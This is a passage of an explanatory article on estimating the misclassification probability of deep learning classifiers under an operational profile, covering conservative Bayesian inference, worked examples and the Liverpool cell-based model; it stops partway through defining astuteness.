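# Conservative Bayesian reliability assessment of deep learning classifiers using operational profiles

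## What is being estimated, and where the method came from

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Deep learning classifiers are neural networks that learn this task from labelled examples, and robots and vehicles use them to recognise what is in front of a camera. Suppose an underwater robot carries a trained classifier that no longer changes. Whoever has to decide whether to deploy the robot would like to know the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next image it receives in use.

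Since 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, have worked on ways to estimate that number and judge how much to trust the estimate. They draw on older work by software reliability engineers, who estimate failure probabilities by running programs on realistic inputs, and by machine learning researchers, who study how small a change to an input can alter a neural network's prediction.

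### The operational profile and the failure probability

How often a classifier errs depends on the inputs it receives. The operational profile (OP) is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two co-authors. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. A 1993 article by Musa extended the idea to other purposes, and the papers on classifiers cite that article for the concept.

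In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) give an early definition of the operational profile as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. They recommend choosing test cases in the same proportions, because nobody can try every combination of inputs to a sizeable program, and a single bit of input may separate a run that succeeds from one that fails. Sampling from the profile is meant to support a statistical claim about the input space without covering all of it.

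The quantity being estimated depends on the kind of system. Flight control software runs continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system acts only when called on, so the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one input drawn at random from the OP. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) treat image classifiers as on-demand systems, since each camera image is a demand. They also point out that a classifier's pfd is what machine learning researchers call generalisation error, as long as every mistake counts as 1 and inputs are weighted by their probability in the OP.

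For classifiers Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, gave this quantity its own name, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), and the symbol λ:

λ = ∫ I(x) · OP(x) dx

The integral runs over all possible inputs x. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it does not, and OP(x) is the probability density of x under the operational profile. If the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum and OP(x) is the probability that the next input is x. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) keep this definition and interpret λ as the share of mistakes in an endless sequence of inputs drawn independently from the profile.

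In an invented example, the robot's classifier mislabels 0.1% of images taken in clear water, 1% of those taken in cloudy water and 10% of those taken in very murky water. At a site where 90% of the images are clear, 9% cloudy and 1% murky, λ is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.001 = 0.0028. If the robot moves to an estuary where the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, λ rises to 0.0325, more than eleven times as much, although the network is unchanged. A classifier's pmi is therefore defined only for a given profile.

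An ordinary accuracy score can give the wrong λ. In the same example, a test set with equal numbers of clear, cloudy and murky images would give an error rate of 3.7%, which is wrong for both sites. The share of errors on a test set is a maximum-likelihood estimate of λ (the value that makes the observed result most probable) only if the test set is a fair sample from the OP. Zhao and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that developers normally collect balanced training data, because they want the network to do well on every category and often do not yet know how people will use it.

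### What a run of correct answers can show

Now let an engineer draw n inputs at random from the OP, run the classifier on each and check every answer. The standard model of such testing makes two assumptions. The tests are independent, so one result does not alter the chances for the next, and λ stays the same throughout. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process, and under it the probability of seeing exactly k failures is the binomial one:

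P(k failures in n tests) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · λᵏ · (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a critical system the interesting case is k = 0, when every test is failure-free. The formula then shrinks to (1 − λ)ⁿ.

Both assumptions can cause problems. Camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent draws, and retraining the network or sending the robot to a new site changes λ. Zhao and colleagues list both points among the open challenges of their 2020 framework. They believe that dependence between tests has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but say this needs further study.

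A frequentist, who reserves probability for the outcomes of repeatable procedures, reasons from the formula like this. If λ were p or more, the chance of n failure-free tests would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Choose n large enough to push that chance down to a small α, and a clean run becomes good evidence against any λ as high as p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the calculation is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 failure-free tests to claim with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a thousand. For one in ten thousand, the number is 29,956. The number of tests needed is roughly 3/p, and if even one fails, that many tests are not enough to support the claim. Each test also needs a trustworthy label, which for images usually means that a person has to look at them.

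The "95%" describes the rule. If engineers apply the rule to a classifier whose λ is 0.001 or higher, they will wrongly pass the classifier at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% probability of having a λ below 0.001. In frequentist statistics, its λ is a fixed but unknown number, so it has no probability distribution.

But the person who must decide about the robot wants such a probability, and Bayesian statistics can provide one. It distinguishes the uncertainty in the world (which image comes next, and whether the classifier gets it right) from the assessor's uncertainty about λ, and describes both with probabilities. The assessor's belief about λ before the tests is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the test results under each value of λ, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives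 the posterior, the assessor's belief after the tests.

An assessor might think that λ is either 0.0005 or 0.002, with equal probability. The probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is 0.606 if λ is 0.0005 and 0.135 if it is 0.002. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the posterior probability of the lower value is therefore 0.606 / (0.606 + 0.135), or about 82%. A colleague who was 90% sure of the lower value before the tests would be about 98% sure after them. The frequentist 95% upper confidence bound on λ from these tests is 0.003, which rules out neither value.

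The Bayesian answer is therefore more useful, but it depends on a prior that somebody has to defend. Real assessors have to consider every value between 0 and 1, rather than just two candidates, and few can justify a full prior distribution over that range. Zhao and colleagues warn in the 2020 framework that when tests turn up few or no failures, a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely, can bias the result in a dangerously optimistic direction because it adds unjustified assumptions. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which requires only a few stated beliefs, such as "probability θ that the pfd is at most ε", and gives the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could produce.

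That still leaves the question of where an engineer would get even one such belief about a neural network.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

There is a large literature on how neural networks behave under small disturbances. A network may label an image correctly but give a different label to a very similar image, called an adversarial example, which a person often can't distinguish from the original. Local robustness is the extent to which a classifier's output stays the same for inputs close to a given input. "Close" usually means inside a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the given one. The papers on the Liverpool model measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, the ball then contains every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than a set amount.

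Dong and colleagues group methods for examining a ball by the question each is used to answer. Some researchers use logical solvers to prove that the ball contains no adversarial example, which is conclusive but becomes impractical as networks and images grow. Others attack the network, using its gradients to search for an adversarial example and measure how small a change is enough to produce one. Both approaches give a yes-or-no result on whether an adversarial example exists within some distance. A newer approach draws random inputs from the ball and estimates what proportion the network labels differently. Dong and colleagues prefer this approach because, they argue, perfect robustness is rarely achievable and every practical application tolerates some risk.

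Even if a solver completes its proof for the ball around one photograph, an engineer learns nothing about λ from it. One reason is that the proof shows only that the classifier gives every input in the ball the same label, not that the label is correct. Zhao, Dong and their co-authors give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust but useless. Their model therefore uses astuteness, the probability that a random input in a region receives its true label.

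Correct labels throughout the ball would not be enough either, because the ball covers only part of the input space, and the proof does not establish how much of the operational profile (OP) falls inside it. Suppose a team certifies the balls around thousands of photographs, every label in them is right, and together the balls hold 1% of the probability in the OP. Then λ can still be anything from 0 to 0.99. For images, this share is probably small, because a new photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle will usually differ from the old one by far more than the radius of a ball.

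Finding an adversarial example also doesn't establish that a network is unreliable. It shows that the network can fail at a particular point, which ordinary use may hardly ever produce. Musa and Ackerman had already distinguished two purposes of testing conventional software: finding the inputs on which a program fails, in order to repair it, and measuring whether it works well enough to release. Attacks on neural networks mostly serve the first purpose. Zhao and colleagues wanted to use the local evidence for the second, so they had to weight each small region by its probability under the OP.

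### How the two lines of work met

Zhao came to the problem from software reliability, having taken his doctorate at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, under Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield. His thesis, Zhao (2016), *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, is about how confident one can be that a piece of software will never fail in a given environment. That question is sensible only for fairly simple programs, and no one would expect an image classifier never to fail, but the way of reasoning carried over. One of the thesis's two themes is the well-known difficulty of specifying a complete prior, which Zhao deals with by working from partial priors and accepting more conservative results. He and three City colleagues had published one of its chapters the year before, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), *Conservative Claims about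 the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*.

Zhao then moved to Heriot-Watt and later to Liverpool, according to his University of Liverpool profile. While at Heriot-Watt, he continued to publish with City researchers, applying conservative Bayesian methods to road tests of self-driving cars. The 2020 safety framework dates from the same period and drew on both Huang's work on verifying neural networks and Zhao's on reliability. Its seven authors came from Heriot-Watt, Liverpool and the defence laboratory. They stated that local robustness evidence alone cannot justify a claim about system safety. They proposed that evidence from building and verifying a network should give some initial confidence in a bound on its pfd, and that operational tests should then raise that confidence through CBI.

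A year later, in August 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues presented a paper introducing the cell-based model at the AISafety workshop of the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference. The model divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each, and adds up these error rates, weighted by the OP. The defence laboratory helped to fund the work. In the acknowledgements, Zhao, Huang and colleagues thank Lorenzo Strigini, who had advised Zhao's doctoral research at City. The longer journal version by Dong, Huang and colleagues adapts the model to larger problems and makes it part of a safety argument for a whole system, with case studies on underwater and ground vehicles. It has a 2022 copyright date, but the University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* lists it in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* for 2023.

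The 2021 cell-based model was meant to supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). It uses standard sampling statistics to produce an estimate of λ, a variance and an upper bound. Despite its ancestry, it is not itself a form of CBI, because it neither searches for a worst-case prior nor updates a belief about λ on operational tests. Zhao and colleagues' earlier study of self-driving cars had a Bayesian mechanism for combining prior knowledge with road tests, but did not show where that knowledge would come from. They present the 2021 paper as a follow-up, "forming the prior knowledge required", and Dong and colleagues repeat the point in the journal version.

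## How conservative Bayesian inference turns tests into a claim

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) grew out of the licensing of the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. In the early 1990s, British experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement, a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be good enough, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that part of the reasoning was roughly that people who were fairly confident the pfd was better than 10⁻⁴ could treat 10⁻³ as if it were the true value. The five City researchers asked whether anyone could ever justify such a step, and they published their answer as the first form of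 CBI.

### Why assessors struggle to state a prior

Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on a prior distribution for λ, let alone the whole distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo offer an explanation in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn whether each was right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software has direct experience of relatively few products, and hardly any of those fail on almost every demand. The expert never learns the true pfd of the most reliable products, because they fail too rarely.

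Analysts often fall back on a standard prior that looks neutral, such as the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, which a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook suggests for this kind of problem, puts extra probability near 0 and 1. The choice of prior matters when the data contain no failures. With a uniform prior, the confidence that λ is at most p after n failure-free tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, so 95% confidence in a bound of 0.001 takes 2,994 tests, one fewer than the frequentist calculation requires. With the Jeffreys prior it takes about 1,920, a reduction of more than a third, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the system.

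A short run of successful tests removes almost all the doubt in a uniform prior, even though that prior implies that the system will fail on half of its inputs. Strigini and Povyakalo call this conservatism "deceptive". Nearly all the probability that the prior assigns to bad systems goes to terrible ones, which would fail within the first few tests, and less than 1% goes to failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01.

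Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults, and uses a uniform prior for the case where it has some. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the calculated chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands is 0.05%. If the assessor keeps the 50% but replaces the uniform part with the least favourable distribution, the chance rises to 17%.

### What an assessor states, and what the method returns

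CBI asks the assessor for less. In their 2020 safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues list four kinds of statement that can serve as partial prior knowledge:

- the mean of λ is at most m;
- λ is at most ε with probability θ;
- λ is exactly 0 with probability θ, which is called the probability of perfection;
- the probability of passing n tests in a row is at least γ.

An assessor can use one of these or combine several. Infinitely many priors are consistent with what the assessor has stated, but a theorem identifies the worst one, so the assessor doesn't have to try them all.

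The theorem an assessor needs depends on what they want to know. Bishop and colleagues bounded the expected probability of failure on the next input (pfd), starting from a confidence bound, with or without a probability of perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo started from a probability of perfection and bounded future reliability, the chance of handling a given number of further demands without failure. In a 2019 conference paper on self-driving cars, Zhao and four co-authors started from a prior confidence bound and derived a third kind of result, the confidence that λ is at most p_req. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) is the longer version. Some combinations of belief and result still had no theorem when the safety framework appeared in 2020.

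### One case derived in full

The third result is the simplest to derive. An assessor believes with probability θ that λ is at most ε, and needs to show that λ is at most a larger value, p_req. The result gives the lowest confidence the assessor could have in that larger bound after the classifier has passed n independent tests without a failure.

Write F for the assessor's prior, whatever it is. By Bayes' rule, each value of λ gets its prior probability multiplied by (1 − λ)ⁿ, the chance of passing all the tests. Add up these products separately on either side of p_req:

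A = ∫ (1 − λ)ⁿ dF(λ), over values λ ≤ p_req

B = ∫ (1 − λ)ⁿ dF(λ), over values λ > p_req

The confidence after testing is A / (A + B), which equals 1 / (1 + B/A). It is lowest when A is as small and B as large as the one stated belief allows.

The stated belief does not require any prior probability to lie between ε and p_req. Any that does counts towards A, and moving it above p_req reduces A and increases B, so the worst prior has none there. It has probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε, and 1 − θ somewhere above p_req.

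Within the lower range, (1 − λ)ⁿ is smallest at the right-hand end, because a system with a higher λ is less likely to pass. So A is smallest when all of θ is at ε, where it equals θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. In the upper range the aim is to make the same expression as large as possible, which means moving the remaining 1 − θ down towards p_req. It can come as close as one likes but cannot reach p_req, because a λ of exactly p_req would meet the requirement. B therefore approaches (1 − θ)(1 − p_req)ⁿ, and the result is

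confidence in p_req ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p_req)ⁿ]

The worst case is thus a two-point prior, in which the system is either barely as good as the assessor hoped or barely too bad to accept. These possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by testing. A λ of 0.5 would weaken the claim much less, because a classifier that bad would almost certainly have failed by the tenth test.

The formula is easier to follow as odds. Before testing, the odds that the system is the good one are θ to 1 − θ. Each failure-free test multiplies them by (1 − ε) / (1 − p_req).

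Take θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p_req = 0.001. The starting odds are 9 to 1, and each test multiplies them by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009, so they double roughly every 770 tests. After 1,000 tests, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.9048 and (1 − p_req)ⁿ is 0.3677. The guaranteed confidence is

0.9 × 0.9048 / (0.9 × 0.9048 + 0.1 × 0.3677) = 0.8143 / 0.8511 = 0.957

or about 96%. For 99% the odds must reach 99 to 1, which is 11 times the starting odds. The number of tests is ln 11 / ln(0.9999 / 0.999) = 2,662.9, so 2,663 tests are enough.

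For comparison, a second assessor has the same stated belief but a complete prior, which spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 0.0001 and the other 10% evenly over all higher values.

| Failure-free tests | Guaranteed confidence that λ ≤ 0.001 | Confidence with the evenly spread prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 99.996% |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 99.9997% |

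Both assessors stated the same belief about λ before testing and saw the same results. After 1,000 tests, the second assessor gives a probability that the classifier is unacceptable about a thousand times lower than the worst case. The difference comes entirely from how the second assessor spread the probabilities, which no evidence supported.

### Where tests stop helping

The number of failure-free tests needed depends heavily on the gap between ε and p_req. Tightening the required bound in the example from 0.001 to 0.0002 raises the number needed for 99% confidence from 2,663 to about 24,000. At 0.00011, it is about 240,000. When p_req equals ε, the factor (1 − ε) / (1 − p_req) is 1, and the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however many tests the classifier passes, because the two points of the worst prior are next to each other and no test can distinguish them.

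The guarantee is zero for any bound stricter than ε. If an assessor has said only that λ is probably at most 0.0001, it could still lie between 0.00009 and 0.0001, so the statement gives no support to a claim of 0.00009. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method, because it keeps the conclusion within what the assessor was prepared to defend. To use CBI, an engineer therefore needs some initial confidence in a bound stricter than the one required.

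A bound on the mean has a similar limitation. Suppose the assessor states only that the expected pfd, E[λ], is at most m. One prior that fits this statement places all its probability at λ = m. Tests cannot change this prior because it contains no uncertainty, so the expected pfd is still m after a million successes. No other prior that fits the statement gives a higher value, because failure-free tests never raise the expected pfd. Testing therefore leaves the guaranteed bound on the expected pfd at m. The same prior also fixes the guaranteed chance of t further successes at (1 − m)ᵗ, however long the test run was.

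Earlier CBI theorems covered only failure-free tests, which suited nuclear protection systems. Zhao and colleagues wanted to assess self-driving cars, some of which had crashed, so their theorem allows for k failures in n trials. To use it, the assessor must also state a lower bound on the failure probability. For cars, they suggest estimating this bound from the rate of catastrophic hardware faults such as a burst tyre.

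Without a floor, the worst prior could place all of θ at zero. A single failure would then refute everything the assessor had believed in the system's favour, and the guaranteed confidence would be zero. The floor prevents this, but a failure can still reduce the confidence sharply. If the classifier in the worked example fails once in 1,000 tests and the floor is 0.00001, the guaranteed confidence falls from 96% to about 19%.

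### A cautious figure for the next input

Bishop and colleagues had a different use in mind. A software component is often part of a larger plant, and engineers analysing the plant want a single failure probability for their calculation. The natural choice is the expected pfd, which accounts for the assessor's uncertainty about λ.

Before any tests, the worst prior puts probability θ on a pfd of ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a pfd of 1, where the system fails on every demand. The expected pfd is therefore at most θε + (1 − θ). However small ε is, this bound cannot fall below 1 − θ. To justify an expected pfd of 10⁻³ from a belief that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. The informal argument questioned at Sizewell can therefore be valid, but on judgement alone it requires more confidence than an expert is likely to have.

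Successful tests quickly lower the guaranteed expected pfd. With 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005, it starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.0030 after one success and 0.00057 after 50. A system that fails every time can't pass even one test, so the second point of the worst prior moves below 1. It moves to the value that makes the expected pfd largest, which is high enough to raise the average but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing. After 50 tests this value is about 0.02, or one failure in 50 demands. The guaranteed figure keeps falling as successful tests accumulate, but it never goes below the expert's original 0.0005.

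A prior is conservative only for a particular question and a particular set of test results. The worst prior for the expected pfd differs from the worst prior for confidence in a bound, whose second point stays next to p_req however many tests are run. Using one in place of the other gives a result that is too favourable. For the earlier assessor with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p_req = 0.001, the worst prior for the expected pfd after 100 failure-free tests has its second point at about 0.0104. Using that prior to calculate confidence in p_req would give 96.2%, when the true guarantee is 90.8%. Bishop and colleagues warned against this substitution, and Zhao and colleagues later plotted several examples of it.

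### Believing that a system might be perfect

Most experts would expect a system's failure probability to keep falling if it went on passing tests indefinitely, and Bishop and colleagues concede that their first result does not reflect this. One remedy is to state a second, stricter confidence bound, but this requires experts to put a number on a very small probability, which they do badly. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable giving some probability that a simple, carefully verified program contains no faults.

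Stating a belief in perfection has a large effect on the result. With 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, but no belief in perfection, the expected pfd after 100 failure-free tests is guaranteed to be at most 0.00054. That bound falls to 0.00028 if 50 of the 99 percentage points are belief in perfection, and to 0.00008 if 90 are.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, had already compared evidence of perfection with estimates of failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo used this idea to derive a worst-case prediction. A program without faults will never fail, so the probability of perfection is a lower bound on the chance of surviving any number of demands. In their example, a system will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor would have to show either a probability of failure on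 demand of about 10⁻⁵ or a 90% probability of perfection. The probability of perfection also stays valid when the operational profile changes, as long as the new use involves the same range of demands and requires the same responses.

A probability of perfection is not very reassuring on its own. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults and, if it is not free of them, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each flight. Few people would accept that risk, so Strigini and Povyakalo add the evidence from failure-free operation.

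Their worst prior has two points, one at zero and one at a positive value, q. After n successes, the chance of passing t further demands is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

where θ is the probability of perfection. This chance is 1 if q is 0, because the system is then certainly perfect. It is also 1 if q is 1, because a single success has then excluded the faulty case. The lowest value lies somewhere in between. When t equals n and θ is 0.5, the lowest value is 82.8%. With θ = 0.9, it is 97.4%. These figures hold for any n, so a year of failure-free operation supports a prediction for a second year at the same rate of use. For longer periods the guarantee declines towards θ.

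One observed failure brings the probability of perfection to zero, and the worst-case assessor must then assume that the pfd is high. Strigini and Povyakalo see this fragility as an advantage. They point out that when a product that people believed to be free of design faults fails, a normal reaction is to withdraw it and look for the cause.

A probability of perfection is harder to justify. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) studies the case in which several earlier systems, built by the same process, have run for a long time without failing. This evidence is still indirect, because no amount of successful operation can prove that those systems were perfect. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to check the theory used to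 predict failure-free operation from confidence in perfection. An image classifier is bound to make some mistakes, so a prior confidence bound is the more plausible starting point.

### Predicting future operation from several beliefs

The early theorems each covered one narrow combination of belief and result, and their proofs had little in common. Salako and Muhammad (2025) provide a more general method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives the probability that the pfd lies in each. Once the system has handled k demands correctly and failed on r, the method gives the lowest possible probability that the system will handle the next m without failure.

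They first prove that, for this calculation, any prior can be replaced by one with a single point in each interval. This reduces an infinite search to a search for a few numbers. If there have been no failures, the worst prior puts all the probability as close to the most damaging value of the pfd as the stated probabilities permit. It uses the upper end of each interval below that value, the lower end of each interval above it, and the value itself in the interval that contains it. The two-point prior of Strigini and Povyakalo is a special case. If there have been failures, there is also a second special value, and the worst prior moves probability away from it.

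Salako and Muhammad compare their results with those from a uniform prior. To be 99% sure that a system will handle the next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests. They then replace this prior with a coarse description of it, which gives only the probabilities of three intervals. The assessor now needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where one of the boundaries is set. About nine tenths of these tests are needed because the assessor no longer assumes that belief is spread evenly within each interval. If one test fails, the uniform prior requires 9,229 tests and the coarse description between about 52,000 and 63,000.

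As the assessor states probabilities for ever narrower intervals, the worst-case answer converges on the ordinary Bayesian one. But an assessor who states probabilities for only two intervals gets a guarantee of zero as soon as there is a failure, regardless of how many successes there have been. The worst prior puts all of the lower interval's probability at a pfd of zero, which the failure rules out, and the stated beliefs then allow a pfd close to 1. Salako and Muhammad think this answer shows that the assessor has no evidence against a very unfavourable possibility, and that dismissing it as too conservative would be a mistake.

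### The worst-case prior as a belief

Statisticians studied problems of this kind before software engineers did. In robust Bayesian analysis, they replace a single prior with a set of priors and calculate the highest and lowest posterior probabilities it allows. If the two are close together, the choice of prior hardly matters. Salako and Muhammad say that their general problem is not new and cite work in this field from the early 1990s. CBI uses much of the same mathematics, but its users look only at the unfavourable end of the range and ask whether the system would be acceptable even there. Salako and Muhammad relate this to a known decision rule, Γ-maximin, under which one chooses the action with the best worst-case expected outcome over a set of priors called Γ.

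An obvious objection is that nobody believes a two-point prior. No engineer thinks that a classifier's λ must be either exactly 0.0001 or slightly above 0.001. If Bayesian probabilities are supposed to express someone's beliefs, it seems odd to base a decision on a distribution that everyone rejects. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case is "too conservative" to represent what an expert thinks about values below the stated bound.

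Salako and Muhammad reply that such two-point priors are only a device for calculating a bound. The assessor's beliefs are the few stated probabilities, and the bound holds for every prior consistent with them. In the worked example, the assessor may have in mind any distribution that gives 90% to values up to 0.0001, or no definite distribution at all. In either case, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least 95.7% after 1,000 failure-free tests.

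This reply is sound if the result is read as a lower bound. It would not justify calling 95.7% the probability that the classifier is acceptable. An assessor who finds the bound absurdly low must have beliefs that are missing from the calculation. Adding them will raise the bound, provided there is evidence to support them.

CBI takes the worst case over every part of the prior that the assessor leaves unspecified, but it assumes that the stated θ and ε are correct. If the evidence supports only 50% confidence in the bound of 0.0001, the guarantee after 1,000 tests is 71%. An assessor who enters 90% anyway will report 96%, and the theorem does not correct for that mistake.

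## Estimating the failure probability cell by cell

In the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose the cell-based model as a source of prior beliefs for conservative Bayesian inference. They demonstrate it on inputs with only two dimensions, where an engineer can examine every cell. Dong and colleagues repeat the example with the same figures in the journal version.

The example comes from a public challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in the unit square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Entrants train a classifier on points drawn from an unknown distribution, then state an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next point. According to the project's code repository, *ReAsDL*, the classifiers for the two-dimensional datasets are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision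 trees, rather than neural networks. The cell-based model works with either kind because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

Its central equation is

λ = Σ OPᵢ · λᵢ

The sum runs over all the cells. OPᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the cell's unastuteness, the probability that the classifier mislabels an input that falls there. If the cells cover the input space without overlapping, the formula follows from the definition of λ without further assumptions. An engineer does need assumptions to estimate tens of thousands of values of OPᵢ and λᵢ from limited data.

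### Cells small enough to have one label

An engineer can measure unastuteness only if the cell has a true label to compare the classifier's answers with. In the model, this label comes from r-separation, the property that inputs with different true labels are at least a distance 2r apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, using the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest training images from different classes were 0.737 apart in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.212 in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 0.094 in SVHN (house numbers) and 0.180 in a subset of ImageNet (photographs).

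These distances are at least three times as large as the changes researchers usually make to such images when testing robustness. The measured distances are 2r, although Dong and colleagues state that r itself is three to seven times the usual change. For SVHN, r is only about one and a half times the usual change of 0.031.

Yang and colleagues wanted to show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. If the classes are 2r apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class will label all real inputs correctly and give the same answer when any of those inputs changes by less than r. They warn that their measurements apply to the datasets and can't be used to determine how close the classes come in the underlying distribution.

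Dong and colleagues base the cell-based model on the stronger assumption that every real classification problem has such an r and that the existing data are enough to estimate it. In the two-dimensional example, they estimate r to be 0.004013 and choose cells with sides of 0.004, which divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They assume that all inputs in a cell share one true label.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used the same points to develop a different robustness measure. They count 4,674 points and give the smallest distance between the classes as 0.008026, which is twice 0.004013. Two points in the same cell can differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so the cells are half as wide as the estimate allows, which leaves some room for error in r.

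Any such error makes r too large. A sample contains only some of the inputs that can occur, so its smallest distance can't be less than the true minimum and will usually be more. More data can reduce the estimate but never increase it. The estimate also depends only on the closest pair of points. Dong and colleagues got an r of 0.002001 for a second synthetic dataset and attributed the lower value to its denser data. They recommend re-estimating r as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells if r has changed much.

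Labelling mistakes cause a different problem. If two identical inputs have different labels, the estimated r is zero and no cell is small enough. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cutting the cost of image classification, reports three duplicate images with different labels among 20,000 from CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 training images to get their figure of 0.094. Removing such images is reasonable if the labels are wrong, but an engineer has to decide whether they are wrong before estimating r. If people really do label the same image differently, r-separation fails.

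The assumption also implies that a strip at least 0.008 wide separates the two classes and that no real input ever falls in it. If every point in the square had a true label, the label would change across a line somewhere between the red and green regions, and points on either side of that line could be arbitrarily close together. Cells inside the strip would have no true label, and their OP should be zero.

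### How likely each cell is

To estimate the OP, Dong and colleagues assume that the dataset is a fair sample from it. Developers often collect data in other ways, but the example leaves that problem aside. The estimator is a kernel density estimate, which puts a smooth hill over each data point and adds up the hills. For n points X₁, …, Xₙ in two dimensions, the estimated density at x is

f(x) = [1 / (n h²)] · Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

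The kernel K sets the shape of the hill, here a Gaussian bell curve, and h sets its width. The papers print the one-dimensional version, with h in place of h². Dong and colleagues chose a width of 0.2 by cross-validation, trying several widths and keeping the one that best predicted data left out of the fit. The cell's estimated OP is the density at its centre multiplied by its area of 0.000016.

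Bootstrapping gives the uncertainty in each cell's OP. It resamples the dataset with replacement many times and refits the density to each new sample. The variance of these densities at the cell's centre, multiplied by the square of the cell's area, is the variance of the cell's OP, V[OPᵢ].

The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, but not how much the smoothing distorts the profile. A width of 0.2 is 50 cells, so the estimator spreads each data point's probability over thousands of cells. If 1% of operational inputs fell in one cell and the rest were spread evenly over the square, the estimator would give that cell an OP of about 0.0000165, some 600 times too low. If the classifier failed throughout the cell, the cell's contribution to λ would be too low by the same factor. Cross-validation might lead to a smaller width for such data, but the estimates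 elsewhere would then be noisier.

The smoothing also fills in any empty strip between the classes. If the strip is about 0.008 wide, an estimator with a width of 0.2 will give the strip's cells nearly the same OP as their neighbours. Near the edges of the square, part of each hill falls outside, so for evenly spread data the OPs of all the cells would add up to only about 0.71. The published formulas don't rescale the OPs to correct for this, so the estimate of λ would be too low.

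### Labels for empty cells

The term astuteness has a stricter meaning in the work of Yang and colleagues, where a classifier is astute at an input only if it gives the right label to every point in the surrounding ball. One wrong point in a million is enough to fail the ball. Dong and colleagues turned this yes-or-no property into a proportion. For a cell c with true label y, they define

astuteness = ∫ I(the classifier gives x the label y) · OP(x | x is in c) dx

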